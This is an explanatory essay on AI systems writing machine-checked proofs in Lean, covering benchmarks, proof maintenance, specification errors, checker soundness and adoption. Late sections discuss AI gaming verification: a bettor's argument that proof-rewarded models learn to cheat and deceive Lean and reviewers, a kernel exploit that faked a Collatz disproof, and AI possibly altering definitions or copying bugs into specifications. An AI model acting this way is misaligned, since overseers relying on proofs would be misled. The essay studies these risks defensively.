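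The new borrow checker that Sergey helped design compares the two paths. The path from `p` to `w` is x·f, and the path from `p` to `u` is x. Taking x off the front of x·f leaves f, so `w` lies inside the data at `u`, and the checker rejects the write. If `w` pointed to `p.y` instead, its path wouldn't start with x, and the write would be safe. Loops and function calls can make a path's length unpredictable, so the checker describes paths with regular expressions, each of which can match many paths.

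Sergey wanted to prove that no program the checker accepts can make such a mistake. He wrote down the checker's rules, and Claude Code, running Opus 4.5 and 4.6, wrote nearly everything else. They had no proof on paper to copy. After 27 working days, they had 39,000 lines of Lean with no gaps. Sergey calls most of the proofs "horribly boring". One central theorem has 41 cases, and each requires checking that 35 facts about the program's state stay true, for 1,435 checks in total.

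In his blog post, Sergey estimated that the proof would have taken him five or six months of full-time work without AI, while the later paper says a person-year. By these estimates, AI made him roughly four to eight times faster, and the real gain was probably larger because he was also doing his university job. The paper puts the saving for an expert at "an order of magnitude or more". These are all guesses, since nobody did the proof by hand for comparison, but Sergey has done several other proofs by hand.

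Claude proposed most of the 35 facts that make up the proof's invariant, and Sergey accepted, reworded or rejected them. Finding and proving invariants was most of the work on seL4, so this is a substantial part of an expert's job. But Claude often chose the wrong strategy when a theorem was new. For example, to show that writing through one reference doesn't break the others, it tried to prove that all references in use are connected by paths, which is false if the program created two of them separately. Sergey instead argued that the old and new values have the same type and therefore the same parts, so every path that worked before the write still works afterwards.

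That argument fails for data that can take several forms. A payment might be made by card, with a card number, or by bank transfer, with an account number, so overwriting one with the other would change which fields the payment has. Claude suggested ways to represent such data, but they didn't solve the problem. Sergey solved it by giving every payment both fields and filling the unused one with a dummy value.

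In a second experiment, he tried to formalize a published result whose authors had only sketched its unusual proof. After about a week with Opus 4.6, he had nothing usable. He thinks the Move proof went better partly because its main technique is 32 years old and the model had seen many examples. Stronger models have come out since, so this failure is weak evidence of what current models can do.

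### From 12.5% to every theorem

In 2025, models still had trouble writing Lean that compiled. The newsletter *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2025) reported results from VeriBench, a benchmark for turning Python programs into Lean programs with tests, theorems and proofs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers failed to compile for seven tasks out of eight.

Dafny was easier. The newsletter reports that success on DafnyBench, where a model supplies missing hints such as invariants, rose from 68% to 96% in a year. But *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the 96% counts every program that at least one of the tested models could finish, and that the best single model finished about 89%.

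By October 2026, several benchmarks had become too easy to be useful. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) reports that a system built around an ordinary frontier model, with no extra training, proved or disproved all 189 tasks in the VERINA benchmark and 597 of 600 conditions that verification tools had generated from programs. The system's developers had to make new tasks to keep measuring its performance.

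*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports proofs of every theorem in a benchmark whose creators had found proof writing to be the main obstacle for frontier models. The median proof took three minutes and cost about a dollar. And in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), Claude Code with Opus 5 needed no special tools to solve all 100 tasks in a subset of VeriSoftBench. But *Vero* (2026), which asks agents to write and prove whole code repositories, was harder:

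| When | Benchmark | What the AI had to do | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | VeriBench | Turn Python into Lean with theorems and proofs | 12.5% compiled for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, almost 60% for a specialized agent |
| 2025 | VerifyThisBench | Write specification, code and proof from an English description | Under 4% |
| 2025 | Vericoding | Write code and proof from a formal specification | 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust, 27% in Lean |
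| August 2026 | Vero | Write and prove whole repositories in Lean | 27 of 43 |
| October 2026 | VERINA | Prove or disprove statements about programs | 189 of 189 |
| October 2026 | VeriContest | Prove theorems about Rust programs | All |
| October 2026 | VeriSoftBench (subset) | Prove theorems from software projects | 100 of 100 |

The tasks differ too much for the table to give a rate of progress. Memorization can't explain the VeriContest result, since no Lean proofs of its theorems existed before, though there were public proofs in another verification language. *RAIN* (2026) reports success rates of over 90% on a collection of Rocq proofs that came out after the models it tested.

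The software around a model also has a large effect on its results. On the VeriSoftBench subset, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 67 tasks in one agent program and 100 in another at the same effort setting, so a low score may be due more to the setup than to the model.

In most of these tests, somebody else had already written the specification. The VeriContest team, which verifies code for customers, doesn't yet know how much of its success will carry over to jobs where it has to write the specifications itself.

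Vero's developers blame its lower scores on the difficulty of organizing a whole repository, and say the agents were good enough at individual proofs. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes much the same problem. The company had AI translate all 1,276 statements in a Rocq textbook into Lean and prove that each translation meant the same as the original. When a model had to translate a statement along with all its dependencies, it never succeeded with more than nine of them. So the company gave the models each dependency already translated and checked, and they completed 97% of the statements without help.

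Six very hard statements were blocking the rest. People solved those in about 15 hours, and AI finished the others. Theorem Labs estimates that the whole job would have taken people 2.75 years, and it claims a 350-fold speed-up. The 15 hours don't include building the tool that broke up the work and generated the specifications, so the saving on this book was smaller than claimed, though the company could reuse the tool on the next one.

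### Fermat in eleven days

In September 2025, Claude still needed Mike Dodds as its project manager to formalize one old paper. In August 2026, according to Anthropic, a team of Claude agents formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in eleven days. People wrote the one-line theorem statement but no other mathematics or Lean, though they occasionally commented on priorities or "offered encouragement".

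The next month, OpenAI announced that it had settled a famous question about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on the problem too, and Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that Lean played a major role in both projects. John D. Cook, in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, was most impressed that OpenAI had needed only 17 hours to verify its 166-page proof in Lean. (He is a different Cook from the one at AWS.)

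In 2005, two experts had estimated that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook takes a 40-hour week. John D. Cook assumed that a page of research takes 20 times as long, which gives

166 × 40 × 20 = 132,800 hours.

The computer was therefore about 7,800 times faster. A reader replied that the computing had cost $1 million to $2 million, enough to pay a mathematician for about 10,000 hours. If so, the computer was only about 13 times cheaper. Both numbers are based on rough guesses, but the second is more relevant to a company deciding whether it can afford a proof.

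Few people with PhDs could settle the Navier-Stokes question, or formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, so AI has exceeded the standard in Goldhaber and Omohundro's forecast.

### Many dull cases

Being able to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem doesn't mean a system can easily verify a database. The theorem fits on one line, and the hard part is finding the ideas that prove it. Each step in a software proof may be easy, but there are very many steps and they depend on one another. Theorem Labs adds that software proofs rely more on brute-force case analysis than mathematical proofs do, and that parts of a program are harder to consider in isolation.

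AI handles the dull cases well, as Move showed, and it can keep working for a long time. Kaashoek and Zeldovich report that Claude worked for 2,153 hours in total on their proof about the xv6 kernel, often with several agents running at once. Their subscriptions cost less than $3,000, or about 45 cents per line of kernel code, not counting rented computers and their own time.

But experts were also heavily involved in the proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich, both professors of computer science, wrote 6,058 prompts, which is about 59 a day for 102 days, or one for every 21 minutes of Claude's work.

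Real databases may need even more help. *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks* (November 2026) described a large gap between the specification of a data system and its code. A specification might require that a completed payment survive a crash. The code does this through many small steps, such as writing to a log and copying data between memory and disk. Somebody has to prove that these steps together have the required effect, however they interleave and whenever a crash happens.

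The paper's approach begins with an automatic search for counterexamples, to avoid spending money on AI attempts to prove something false. It also suggests giving AI a library of reusable facts about databases, but leaves open whether anyone can write one. The facts would have to be general enough to apply to other databases but specific enough to save much work.

### Proofs that need repair

Unlike a proof of a mathematical theorem, a proof about software may no longer apply after programmers change the code. Byron Cook told Cognitive Revolution that academics can celebrate once they finish a proof, whereas his teams then have to keep repairing it. Even renaming a variable can turn a three-second solver run into one that takes 400 seconds or never ends.

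The reactor software from the introduction shows how much these repairs vary. Suppose its loop for finding the highest temperature reading is in a function called `highest`. If a programmer renames the function `peak`, the program works as before, but a proof that refers to `highest` will fail until someone changes that one word. If the programmer makes the loop run through the list backwards, the result is the same, but someone has to restate the invariant and repair the steps that use it. If the program starts ignoring readings from broken sensors, the old specification is wrong, so repairing the proof alone won't help.

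*How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) tested whether valid Lean proofs still passed after changes to the code that left the program's behaviour the same. Some broke because they relied on details of how the code was written, but replacing a single name was enough to fix many of these. A broken proof therefore doesn't necessarily take much work to repair.

A bigger change broke the proof of CertiGC, a verified garbage collector. Its developers added support for data that programs can modify, and the collector's old invariant no longer held. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) describes how people began strengthening the code, specification and proof by hand, then used OpenAI's Codex for the remaining repairs. Codex edited the proofs, ran the checker, read the errors and suggested intermediate facts. The developers call this supervised maintenance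 rather than autonomous proving, and they still had to check that no repair had weakened a theorem statement.

Claude was also best at repair in the Move project. When Sergey added lists to the language, Claude updated more than 30 files in a day, because most needed the same kind of change. Adding data with several forms took five days, because Claude needed Sergey's new representation for it. Microsoft's SymCrypt team has had a similar experience with cryptographic code it keeps optimizing for new processors. Lean quotes Son Ho of that team as saying, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it."

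Re-verifying seL4 after one small change took about a person-year. Nobody has repeated that change with AI, and *Vero* leaves maintenance for future benchmarks. So there are good examples of AI repairing proofs, but no good estimate of how much work it takes to keep a large proof up to date for ten years.

### Whose timing was better

The safety proponents' timing has been better on theorem proving. Goldhaber and Omohundro gave a date two years ahead, and AI had met their standard by then. They deserve only part of the credit because they were passing on other researchers' estimate. Many verification practitioners, by contrast, were surprised by how fast AI improved. In September 2025, Galois published Dodds's remark that he found Claude's ability to prove theorems "very surprising", and de Moura has said that people did not expect the zlib proof to be possible yet.

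Practitioners' predictions were cautious but not wrong. Kleppmann expected full automation in the "next few years", a period that has barely begun, and it is already close for benchmark problems that come with specifications. Experts still guide the work on a kernel or a new theory, so his timing may be about right for the software that matters most. Results are also mixed for the "afternoon" forecast. *Vero* found that agents could write and prove 27 repositories, but the best setup failed on the remaining 16.

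The safety proponents' forecasts were less accurate when they depended on people using the proofs. AI has not replaced the world's insecure software, and Goldhaber will very probably lose his bet about the lock. Kathleen Fisher's view that motivation would matter more than technology has held up better, although she gave no date either.

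## Which tasks remain once models write the proofs

Proving is only one part of verification, and the forecasters expect AI to take it over. Somebody also has to choose the properties a program should have, write them in logic, model the code and the machine it runs on, find invariants, and check that the definitions mean what people think they mean. The forecasters divide up this work differently:

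| Task | Kleppmann | De Moura | Cook | Dodds | Safety proponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing properties | People | AI drafts, people decide | People, prompted by examples | People, who often can't agree | People, with AI looking for gaps |
| Writing them in logic | AI helps translate | AI drafts | AI translates several times | AI, if the property is clear | People, with help from AI |
| Modelling code and hardware | – | Mostly avoided by writing programs in Lean | Experts, with growing help from AI | – | Experts and AI, who also model the physical world |
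| Finding invariants | AI | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Proving | AI | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Auditing definitions | Somebody must, but the risk is manageable | People | People, using cases read back to them | Expert readers | People and AI |

A dash means no clear forecast. Some entries are inferences from how people worked, such as Dodds in his 2025 experiment. The last column mostly follows Tegmark and Omohundro.

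Cook told Software Engineering Daily that people would still have to decide what agents may do, "as a society, or as a leadership team, or as a family". He imagines companies publishing their definitions of confidentiality or availability for others to copy. Copying would save a lot of work, but bad definitions would spread as easily as good ones.

### A sorting routine that returns nothing

Suppose a programmer asks for a routine that sorts a list of numbers, and a model translates the request as "the output is in order". In logic, for all positions *i* < *j* in the output,

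output[*i*] ≤ output[*j*]

Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) point out in *claimcheck* that if a specification requires only that a program return numbers in order, the program can satisfy it by ignoring its input and returning an empty list. An empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order, so the proof is short and valid.

The specification also has to require that the routine keep the numbers it received. Asking for the same values isn't quite enough, because the routine could still drop or add duplicates. Every value *v* has to occur equally often in both lists:

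count(*v*, output) = count(*v*, input)

For the input 3, 1, 3, the conditions give these results:

| Output | In order | Same values | Same count of each value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty list | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 1, 3 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 1, 1, 3 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 3, 1, 3 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 1, 3, 3 | Pass | Pass | Pass |

A reader could have caught the original gap by asking whether a trivial program would satisfy the specification. AlphaVerus, a system that Amster and colleagues cite, tries to find such a program automatically. A solver can also search for two different outputs that the specification allows for the same input. With only the order condition, the solver could return the empty list and a list containing only 7. Adding the count condition rules out any such pair.

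Finding a pair doesn't always reveal a mistake, though. If a shop sorts its customers by age, two 40-year-olds can appear in either order, and only the shop knows whether they should keep their original order.

### Testing the remedies

De Moura's remedy is to use a simple, slow program as the specification. For sorting, the program could take the numbers one at a time and insert each into its place among those already sorted. Any programmer can read this, and anyone can run it on 3, 1, 3 and look at the result. A fast routine that always returned an empty list could not be proved equivalent to this program.

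But a slow program used as a specification can also require behavior that nobody needs. The usual insertion routine keeps customers of the same age in their original order, so a faster method that doesn't would fail the proof even if the shop doesn't care about that order. Some properties, such as "nobody else can read this file", are not calculations, so no slow program computes them. Galois' *Generative AI for Specifications*, an undated essay that mentions GPT-4 as a current model, lists reference programs as one kind of specification, along with state machines, code contracts and test cases, and notes that one system may need all of them.

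Cook's remedy, which AWS already uses in its Automated Reasoning checks, is to have a prover compare several machine translations of a request. If the request is to sort customers by name, all the translations might compare letters by their numeric codes, which put every capital before every small letter, so that "Zhang" comes before "adams". The prover would confirm that the translations agree, even though they would all be wrong for a phone list. Using models from different companies should help a little, but they were trained on much of the same text and may produce the same error.

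The same product describes corner cases in plain language, which would work very well on the sorting example. People can object to "if the input is 3, 1, 3, the output may be empty" without knowing logic. The product would also expose the problem with names if it happened to pick a lowercase name. But examples about the output can't reveal problems with things the formula never mentions, such as the routine also overwriting the customer's original list.

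Such examples may also help people less than expected. Alcino Cunha of the University of Minho ran a large study of students learning Alloy, a specification language whose tool draws a picture of a case that the student got wrong. Of the hints he tested, only pointing to the exact location of the error helped students right away, and none helped them remember more later. But those students were learning to write specifications, which is harder than approving or rejecting a sentence in English.

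### How good machine-written specifications are

An internal review of the 2025 vericoding benchmark found about a tenth of its specifications too weak and another sixth poorly translated, according to Amster and colleagues. The success rates that Tegmark presented in 2025 come from this benchmark, so more than a quarter of the problems behind them may have specified the wrong program.

Amster and colleagues built a tool that checks whether a specification matches the original request, without involving a person. One model describes the specification in English without seeing the request, and another compares that description with the request. In one test, the request was to remove the first element of an array, but the contract described an array without its last element. The description made the difference obvious. A model that had read the request would be more likely to describe the contract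 as if it matched.

The test covered 3,234 pairs of requests and specifications in Dafny, Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. The score is the average of the share of good specifications accepted and the share of faulty ones caught. Asking a model whether the request and specification matched scored between 79.6 and 84.0, depending on the language, while the tool scored between 87.9 and 93.1. Dafny's verifier had accepted all 182 faulty Dafny contracts.

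Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. In Lean, the tool caught 88.4% of the faulty statements, while a model that answered in one step using a list of mistakes to look for caught 95.9%. Someone who mainly worries about accepting faulty statements would prefer the one-step method there. A stronger model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 91.4 to 94.8 without any help, and reading back added almost nothing to what the list gave it. So this problem is shrinking as models improve, at least for short specifications. Many of the faults were also easy to spot because the researchers had made them by turning a statement into its opposite.

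Models do much worse when they also see a program that may be wrong. For *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues (not the team that translated CompCert) collected 1,403 C programs from programming contests, 903 of which gave wrong answers. They showed three models, including GPT-5.5, each program and the problem it was supposed to solve, and asked for a specification. A good specification should make the proof fail if the program is wrong.

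Only about a quarter of the wrong programs got a specification that was valid and faithful to the problem. Most of the other specifications had syntax errors, described the problem incorrectly or were too complicated for the researchers to classify. Between 4% and 9% of the wrong programs passed, which is the dangerous result. In most of those cases, the model had copied the bug into the specification. The researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning, and stronger models exist, so current systems probably do better.

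For one correct program in the study, a specification that copied the code was easier to prove than one that followed the request. The program solves a contest problem about a diamond of squares. The diamond of order 1 is a single cell, and each new order adds all the neighbouring cells, so the sizes are 1, 5, 13 and so on. The program calculates the size directly as 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it put the same formula in the specification, and the proof passed immediately. When it was also given the problem, it wrote the step-by-step definition, which was closer to the request, but the automatic prover couldn't show that the definition and the formula agree. Across the three models, adding the problem text lowered the share of correct programs that passed from 22.7% to 18.5%. A company that measured its progress by the number of finished proofs would therefore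 reward specifications that repeat the code.

A few tests are an effective defence against wrong specifications. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment with 110 Dafny programs. For one of them, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a contract for a search routine that allowed meaningless negative results. The verifier accepted the contract, but the accompanying tests exposed the mistake. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of 420 tasks from real Python and Java projects, uses a similar idea. It scores a specification's completeness by how well the specification distinguishes correct code from defective code, because there is usually no single "right" specification to compare it with.

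These tests only work if someone knows the right answers, and a customer may not have thought about them. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) notes that software requirements are often incomplete or ambiguous, whereas a mathematical theorem is normally complete and unambiguous before anyone formalizes it. A good translator should therefore point out the ambiguity instead of silently choosing a reading.

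### The view from Dagstuhl

In September 2025, researchers met at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, to discuss specifications in the age of AI. Chechik, Kang and colleagues report in *Specification Engineering* that the participants could not agree on what a specification is. Some took it to mean a description of what a program should do, while others thought almost any software document could count, including the code.

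The group on language models thought the models were good at drafting specifications, offering several readings of a vague request and explaining formulas. It "strongly rejected" using them for the verification itself, and wanted people to understand, validate and choose among the drafts. It also worried that a model writing both the code and the specification could make the same mistake in both, and Wang and colleagues' results a year later suggest that this worry was justified.

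Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed gave people and AI agents the same task, designing adaptable search-and-rescue drones. The agents' documents looked like specifications, but the agents had fixed details too early and used terms inconsistently. He called these documents "specifictions". The findings are preliminary and come from 2025 models, but someone would still have to tell a stronger model what a rescue team wants.

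Checking a specification can take more work than writing it. Pamela Zave of Princeton said that 62% of her formal model of network architecture is there only to validate the rest. If AI writes formal models, it could also write much of the material that validates them, which may be a better use of AI than producing more proofs.

### Definitions too long to read

*Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) presents formal proof as a way for people to supervise AI that is cleverer than they are. The proof checker checks the proof, so a person has to examine and understand only the theorem's statement, definitions and assumptions, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

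Even a short statement that looks right can be wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician's guide to such claims, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* if *n* is at least 3. This version is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mistake would soon be noticed, because a false statement has no proof. A statement that is too weak can still be proved, so the mistake is easier to miss, as the sorting example shows.

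Some statements are very long. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib, Lean's carefully reviewed mathematical library. A statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, which AI wrote. The company Axiom has proved the classification in Lean, but according to Xena, nobody is known to have carefully checked all the definitions. The best evidence that the statement is right is that the AI managed to prove it, since a random mistake in a definition would probably make such a theorem false. But this wouldn't reassure anyone who suspected the AI of changing the definitions to make the proof possible.

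A reader also has to check which theorem the Lean file proves. OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said it did, but a hurried reader could easily assume so.

The amount to audit is growing fast. Hales (2026) notes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that his formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. By May 2026, a group at Meta had used AI to translate large parts of 26 mathematics textbooks into formal language, and the goal of another project is to translate all known mathematics. Mathematicians can share the work of checking a definition and then use it for decades, but a company's definitions, such as what counts as an active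 customer, usually apply only to that company and may change the next year.

*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that a valid Lean proof may differ from the written proof it supposedly translates, and that this happened with OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result. It also proves that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than any problem a computer can solve. The mismatch between proofs matters to people who want to learn from the written argument, but the theorem is still proved as long as the Lean statement is correct. The mismatch hardly matters for software, because few programs come with a written proof. The ambiguity result does apply to software, because programs come with written requirements. It means that no translator can always be right, but one could still be usually right and ask for clarification when it is unsure.

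### Modelling the language, the machine and the world

A right specification and a valid proof still don't help if the model of the programming language is wrong. Some sorting routines repeatedly cut a list in half, and a natural way to find the middle is

middle = (low + high) / 2

If the formal model of the language treats whole numbers as unlimited, the proof succeeds. But if the real language uses 32-bit numbers that wrap around when they get too large, the program can fail on an enormous list. With low = 1,500,000,000 and high = 1,600,000,000, their sum becomes −1,194,967,296, and the program looks for an element at a negative position.

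*Your guide to formal verification when machines write Lean proofs* (Hirai, 2026) recommends simple languages whose definitions fit into a few pages rather than tens of thousands, so that anyone interested can compare the model with what they know. This is good advice for new programs but does little for the billions of lines of code that already exist in complicated languages.

Cook told Software Engineering Daily that verification teams normally don't prove the language runtime, the compiler or the processor correct. They have to choose what to assume about these parts and write those assumptions in a form their tools can handle, which few people can do well. He says AI is making this encoding "dramatically easier". AI can also help test a model of a processor by running thousands of small programs on both the model and the real machine and comparing the results. A processor is easier to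 check this way than customers' wishes are, because it gives the same answer every time.

Safety proponents need the most from models, because their guarantees extend to the physical world. Nobody can write a formula for what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, but Ekaterina Komendantskaya of Heriot-Watt University described a partial solution at Dagstuhl. When engineers know the distance at which a car must brake or the dose at which a drug becomes dangerous, they can specify the neural network's output in those terms. She used a language called Vehicle to verify a simple car that a neural network steers under uncertain conditions. The proof still depends on somebody knowing the critical distance and how much the sensors can err.

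Matthew Dwyer of the University of Virginia suggested training another model to generate realistic camera images that fit a description, such as a wet road with a cyclist ahead. Engineers could then test the system on these images. The images match the description with high probability, so the tests give a statistical claim about the cases tried rather than a proof.

*Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) reports better results for translation. In three scenarios involving systems with software and physical parts, language models extracted requirements from ordinary text, identified those that nobody could check, and turned the rest into correct queries. But the language models had a model of each system to work with, and building that system model is the step that safety proponents need most.

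A three-person working group at Dagstuhl thought it was a bad idea to encourage non-experts to use AI to model a field, since they can't tell whether the output is right. The group thought experts could benefit a lot, for example by using AI to find failures they had overlooked. If the group is right, a world model for a DNA laboratory would still need biologists, even if AI wrote every formula. Dickson doubts that anyone could model living things well enough, and these experiments don't resolve that doubt.

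### Whether the checker can be fooled

Every proof also relies on the program that checks it. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, produced with AI assistance, that seemed to disprove the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number *n* with 3*n* + 1, you always reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the file, and so did a week-old version of Nanoda, an independent checker written in another language.

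The disproof was false. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that each checker had failed to check something, and that the two mistakes were unrelated. Nanoda's mistake had already been fixed in newer versions, and Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour of the report, three days after Kumar published the file.

Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of Isabelle, took this as a sign that extra checkers aren't worth much. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) compares them to towing a spare car in case of a breakdown and finding that the spare doesn't work either. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to search for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that Nanoda had caught every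 one it found. These mistakes came from a deliberate search, so Paulson may still be right that no independent checker had ever caught an error that a kernel missed in a proof people relied on.

A second checker protects well against accidents, but an attacker can study both checkers and combine their weaknesses, as happened with the Collatz file. It therefore helps to have many checkers and to keep them up to date. By December, a public collection had 36 checkers for Lean.

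A checker that has itself been proved correct is a stronger defence. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner describes how he first tried to build one that would justify each step in set theory, but it was too slow. His next attempt became the verified kernel that Lean released in October. De Moura reports that it checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds and executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel. Size is becoming a problem, though. One Lean project already has more than 50 million lines, and people are proposing libraries of over a billion, which the current way of running external checkers can't handle.

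The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, provided a demanding test. On November 20, Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of 17 million lines. On the same day, Andrew Sutherland of MIT reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 of its modules had compiled and that Nanoda had accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes. The next day, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result after checking four things:

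1. Experts had already vetted the statement, which was part of Mathlib.
2. The code compiled on dozens of people's machines.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved was exactly that statement.
4. Several checkers accepted the proof, including the verified ones.

People ran the last check on an exported copy that contained only data, so that no hidden code in the proof could interfere. The whole process took a day, but it would have taken much longer if the statement had needed 10,000 lines of new definitions.

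In September 2026, two specialists bet $256 on whether such checks will keep working. The question is whether, within a year, someone will post an AI-written Lean proof of an apparently important result with a flaw that goes unnoticed through at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean programmers. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtle mistake in the statement. The proof must also pass Comparator, a tool that checks whether a file proves a given statement without extra assumptions. The loser pays a charity of the winner's choice.

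The bettor who expects this to happen has worked in both formal methods and cybersecurity. He argues that AI companies increasingly train models by rewarding them for proofs that Lean accepts, and that models trained this way tend to cheat. A model that learned to deceive both Lean and its reviewers would also be a safety problem well beyond mathematics. He concedes that reviewers could easily see the cheating in the Collatz file.

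His opponent, who writes and reviews code that extends Lean, also expects more bugs and cheating, but he thinks people would find any trick in time. Cheating requires unusual code, which is fairly easy to search for, and Lean lets people inspect a suspicious proof in many ways. A trick that gets past one kind of inspection will probably look odd in another. He worries more about huge proofs, where a small trick is harder to notice.

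Breitner wrote in December that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. The verified kernels, which came out after the bet, also make it harder to win the bet by exploiting such a bug. But they correctly accept a valid proof of the wrong statement, so a mistake in thousands of lines of definitions now seems more likely than a bug in Lean to let a flawed result last 48 hours.

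## Whether cheaper proofs lead to wide use

A sound checker and a careful specification protect people only if the software they run has been verified. By December 2026, the evidence supported calling formal methods mainstream only in the least demanding sense, and only at a few very large companies. These companies had built proofs into their products, and customers used the products without noticing the proofs. Verified components were spreading in cryptography but not far beyond it. There was little sign that ordinary developers were writing or approving formal specifications.

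Hidden proofs are the easiest to document. Clark Barrett, who co-created the SMT solver cvc5, says in Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it* that Amazon's production systems call it "billions of times a day". But AWS used solvers before AI wrote proofs, so the best-documented kind of adoption is also the least attributable to AI. Smaller companies have fewer results to report. Chiari (2025), who studied a formal-methods framework widely used in Europe, describes companies that apply such methods in isolated pockets, with few success stories.

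### Components with proofs

The Signal proofs show that verified components are still far from wide use. They cover machine instructions, but EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that they apply to a test program for one-to-one messaging rather than the whole library. Anthropic's proofs about 123 open-source libraries are closer to wide use because developers already use those libraries, though each new release needs a new proof. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the volume of "formally verified software" by perhaps 1,000. That is an estimate of supply, and a library can have a proof without anyone choosing it for that reason.

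Outside Amazon, the clearest case of people treating proofs as a requirement is Ethereum, a blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain together). The Ethereum Foundation's *Formal Verification and the $20M zkEVM Initiative* describes a project to verify critical cryptographic components, and calls such assurance "not optional" in a system securing hundreds of billions of dollars.

Ethereum's developers turned to formal verification early because they are about to lose a safeguard. Today, every participating computer repeats every transaction, and the computers run several independently written programs, so a bug in one program makes its results differ from the others'. To handle more transactions, the developers want one machine to do the work and publish a short cryptographic proof that it ran the program correctly, which everyone else can check quickly. The software that produces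 these proofs is called a zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM. The proofs show only that a program ran as written on one input, so they are not formal verification. If the program is wrong, everyone accepts the wrong result. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (CC, 2026) points out that only one implementation then matters, so having several no longer protects the network.

Bugs would also be hard, perhaps impossible, to trace, according to zkSecurity's *The Final Form of Software Development*, because investigators would have little to look at except cryptographic data that resembles random numbers. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* adds that a bug in a single step of the underlying cryptography silently invalidates every proof a zkVM produces.

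### Adding two numbers on Ethereum

Ethereum's instructions are also easy to specify. In a project called evm-asm, AI agents write each one directly in the instruction set of RISC-V, a simple processor design, and prove it correct in Lean. Take addition. Ethereum's numbers have 256 bits and the processor handles 64 at a time, so the program splits each number into four pieces and adds them from the right, carrying as in school arithmetic. It detects a carry by checking whether the sum came out smaller than one of the numbers added. (With only two digits, 70 + 50 leaves 20, which is less than 50.)

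After the first pair of pieces, a carry can arise in two ways: from adding the two pieces, or from adding the incoming carry to their sum. A program that forgot the second check would calculate

(2¹²⁸ − 1) + 1 = 0

With random inputs, this bug would show up about once in 18 billion billion tests. A careful tester would probably try that sum by hand, but an attacker would too, and other instructions have less obvious edge cases. In the specification, *a* + *b* replaces *b*, and about 20 lines of Lean prove that the program's 30 instructions do this for all inputs.

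CC reported that by May 2026 the project had about 1.8 million lines and proofs for at least 52 instructions. Its developer sometimes approves the agents' changes by phone, at 200 to 600 a day.

The developer could have written the code in C and used CompCert, the verified compiler. But code compiled with CompCert runs 15% to 20% slower than code from an ordinary compiler set to a higher optimization level, and the goal for Ethereum is to produce a proof for a whole block of transactions within seconds. A correctness proof evidently isn't enough to make a component the standard choice if it makes the software slower.

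The Foundation also wants proofs about the cryptography itself. Deployed systems aim for 128 bits of security, meaning roughly that a cheater's chance of success is at most one in 2¹²⁸, but the full guarantee holds only if certain mathematical conjectures are true. In August 2026, the Foundation opened a contest in which anyone can use AI agents to try to raise the proven security level of one such system towards 128 bits, and Lean checks every entry (Ethereum Foundation, *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration*, 2026).

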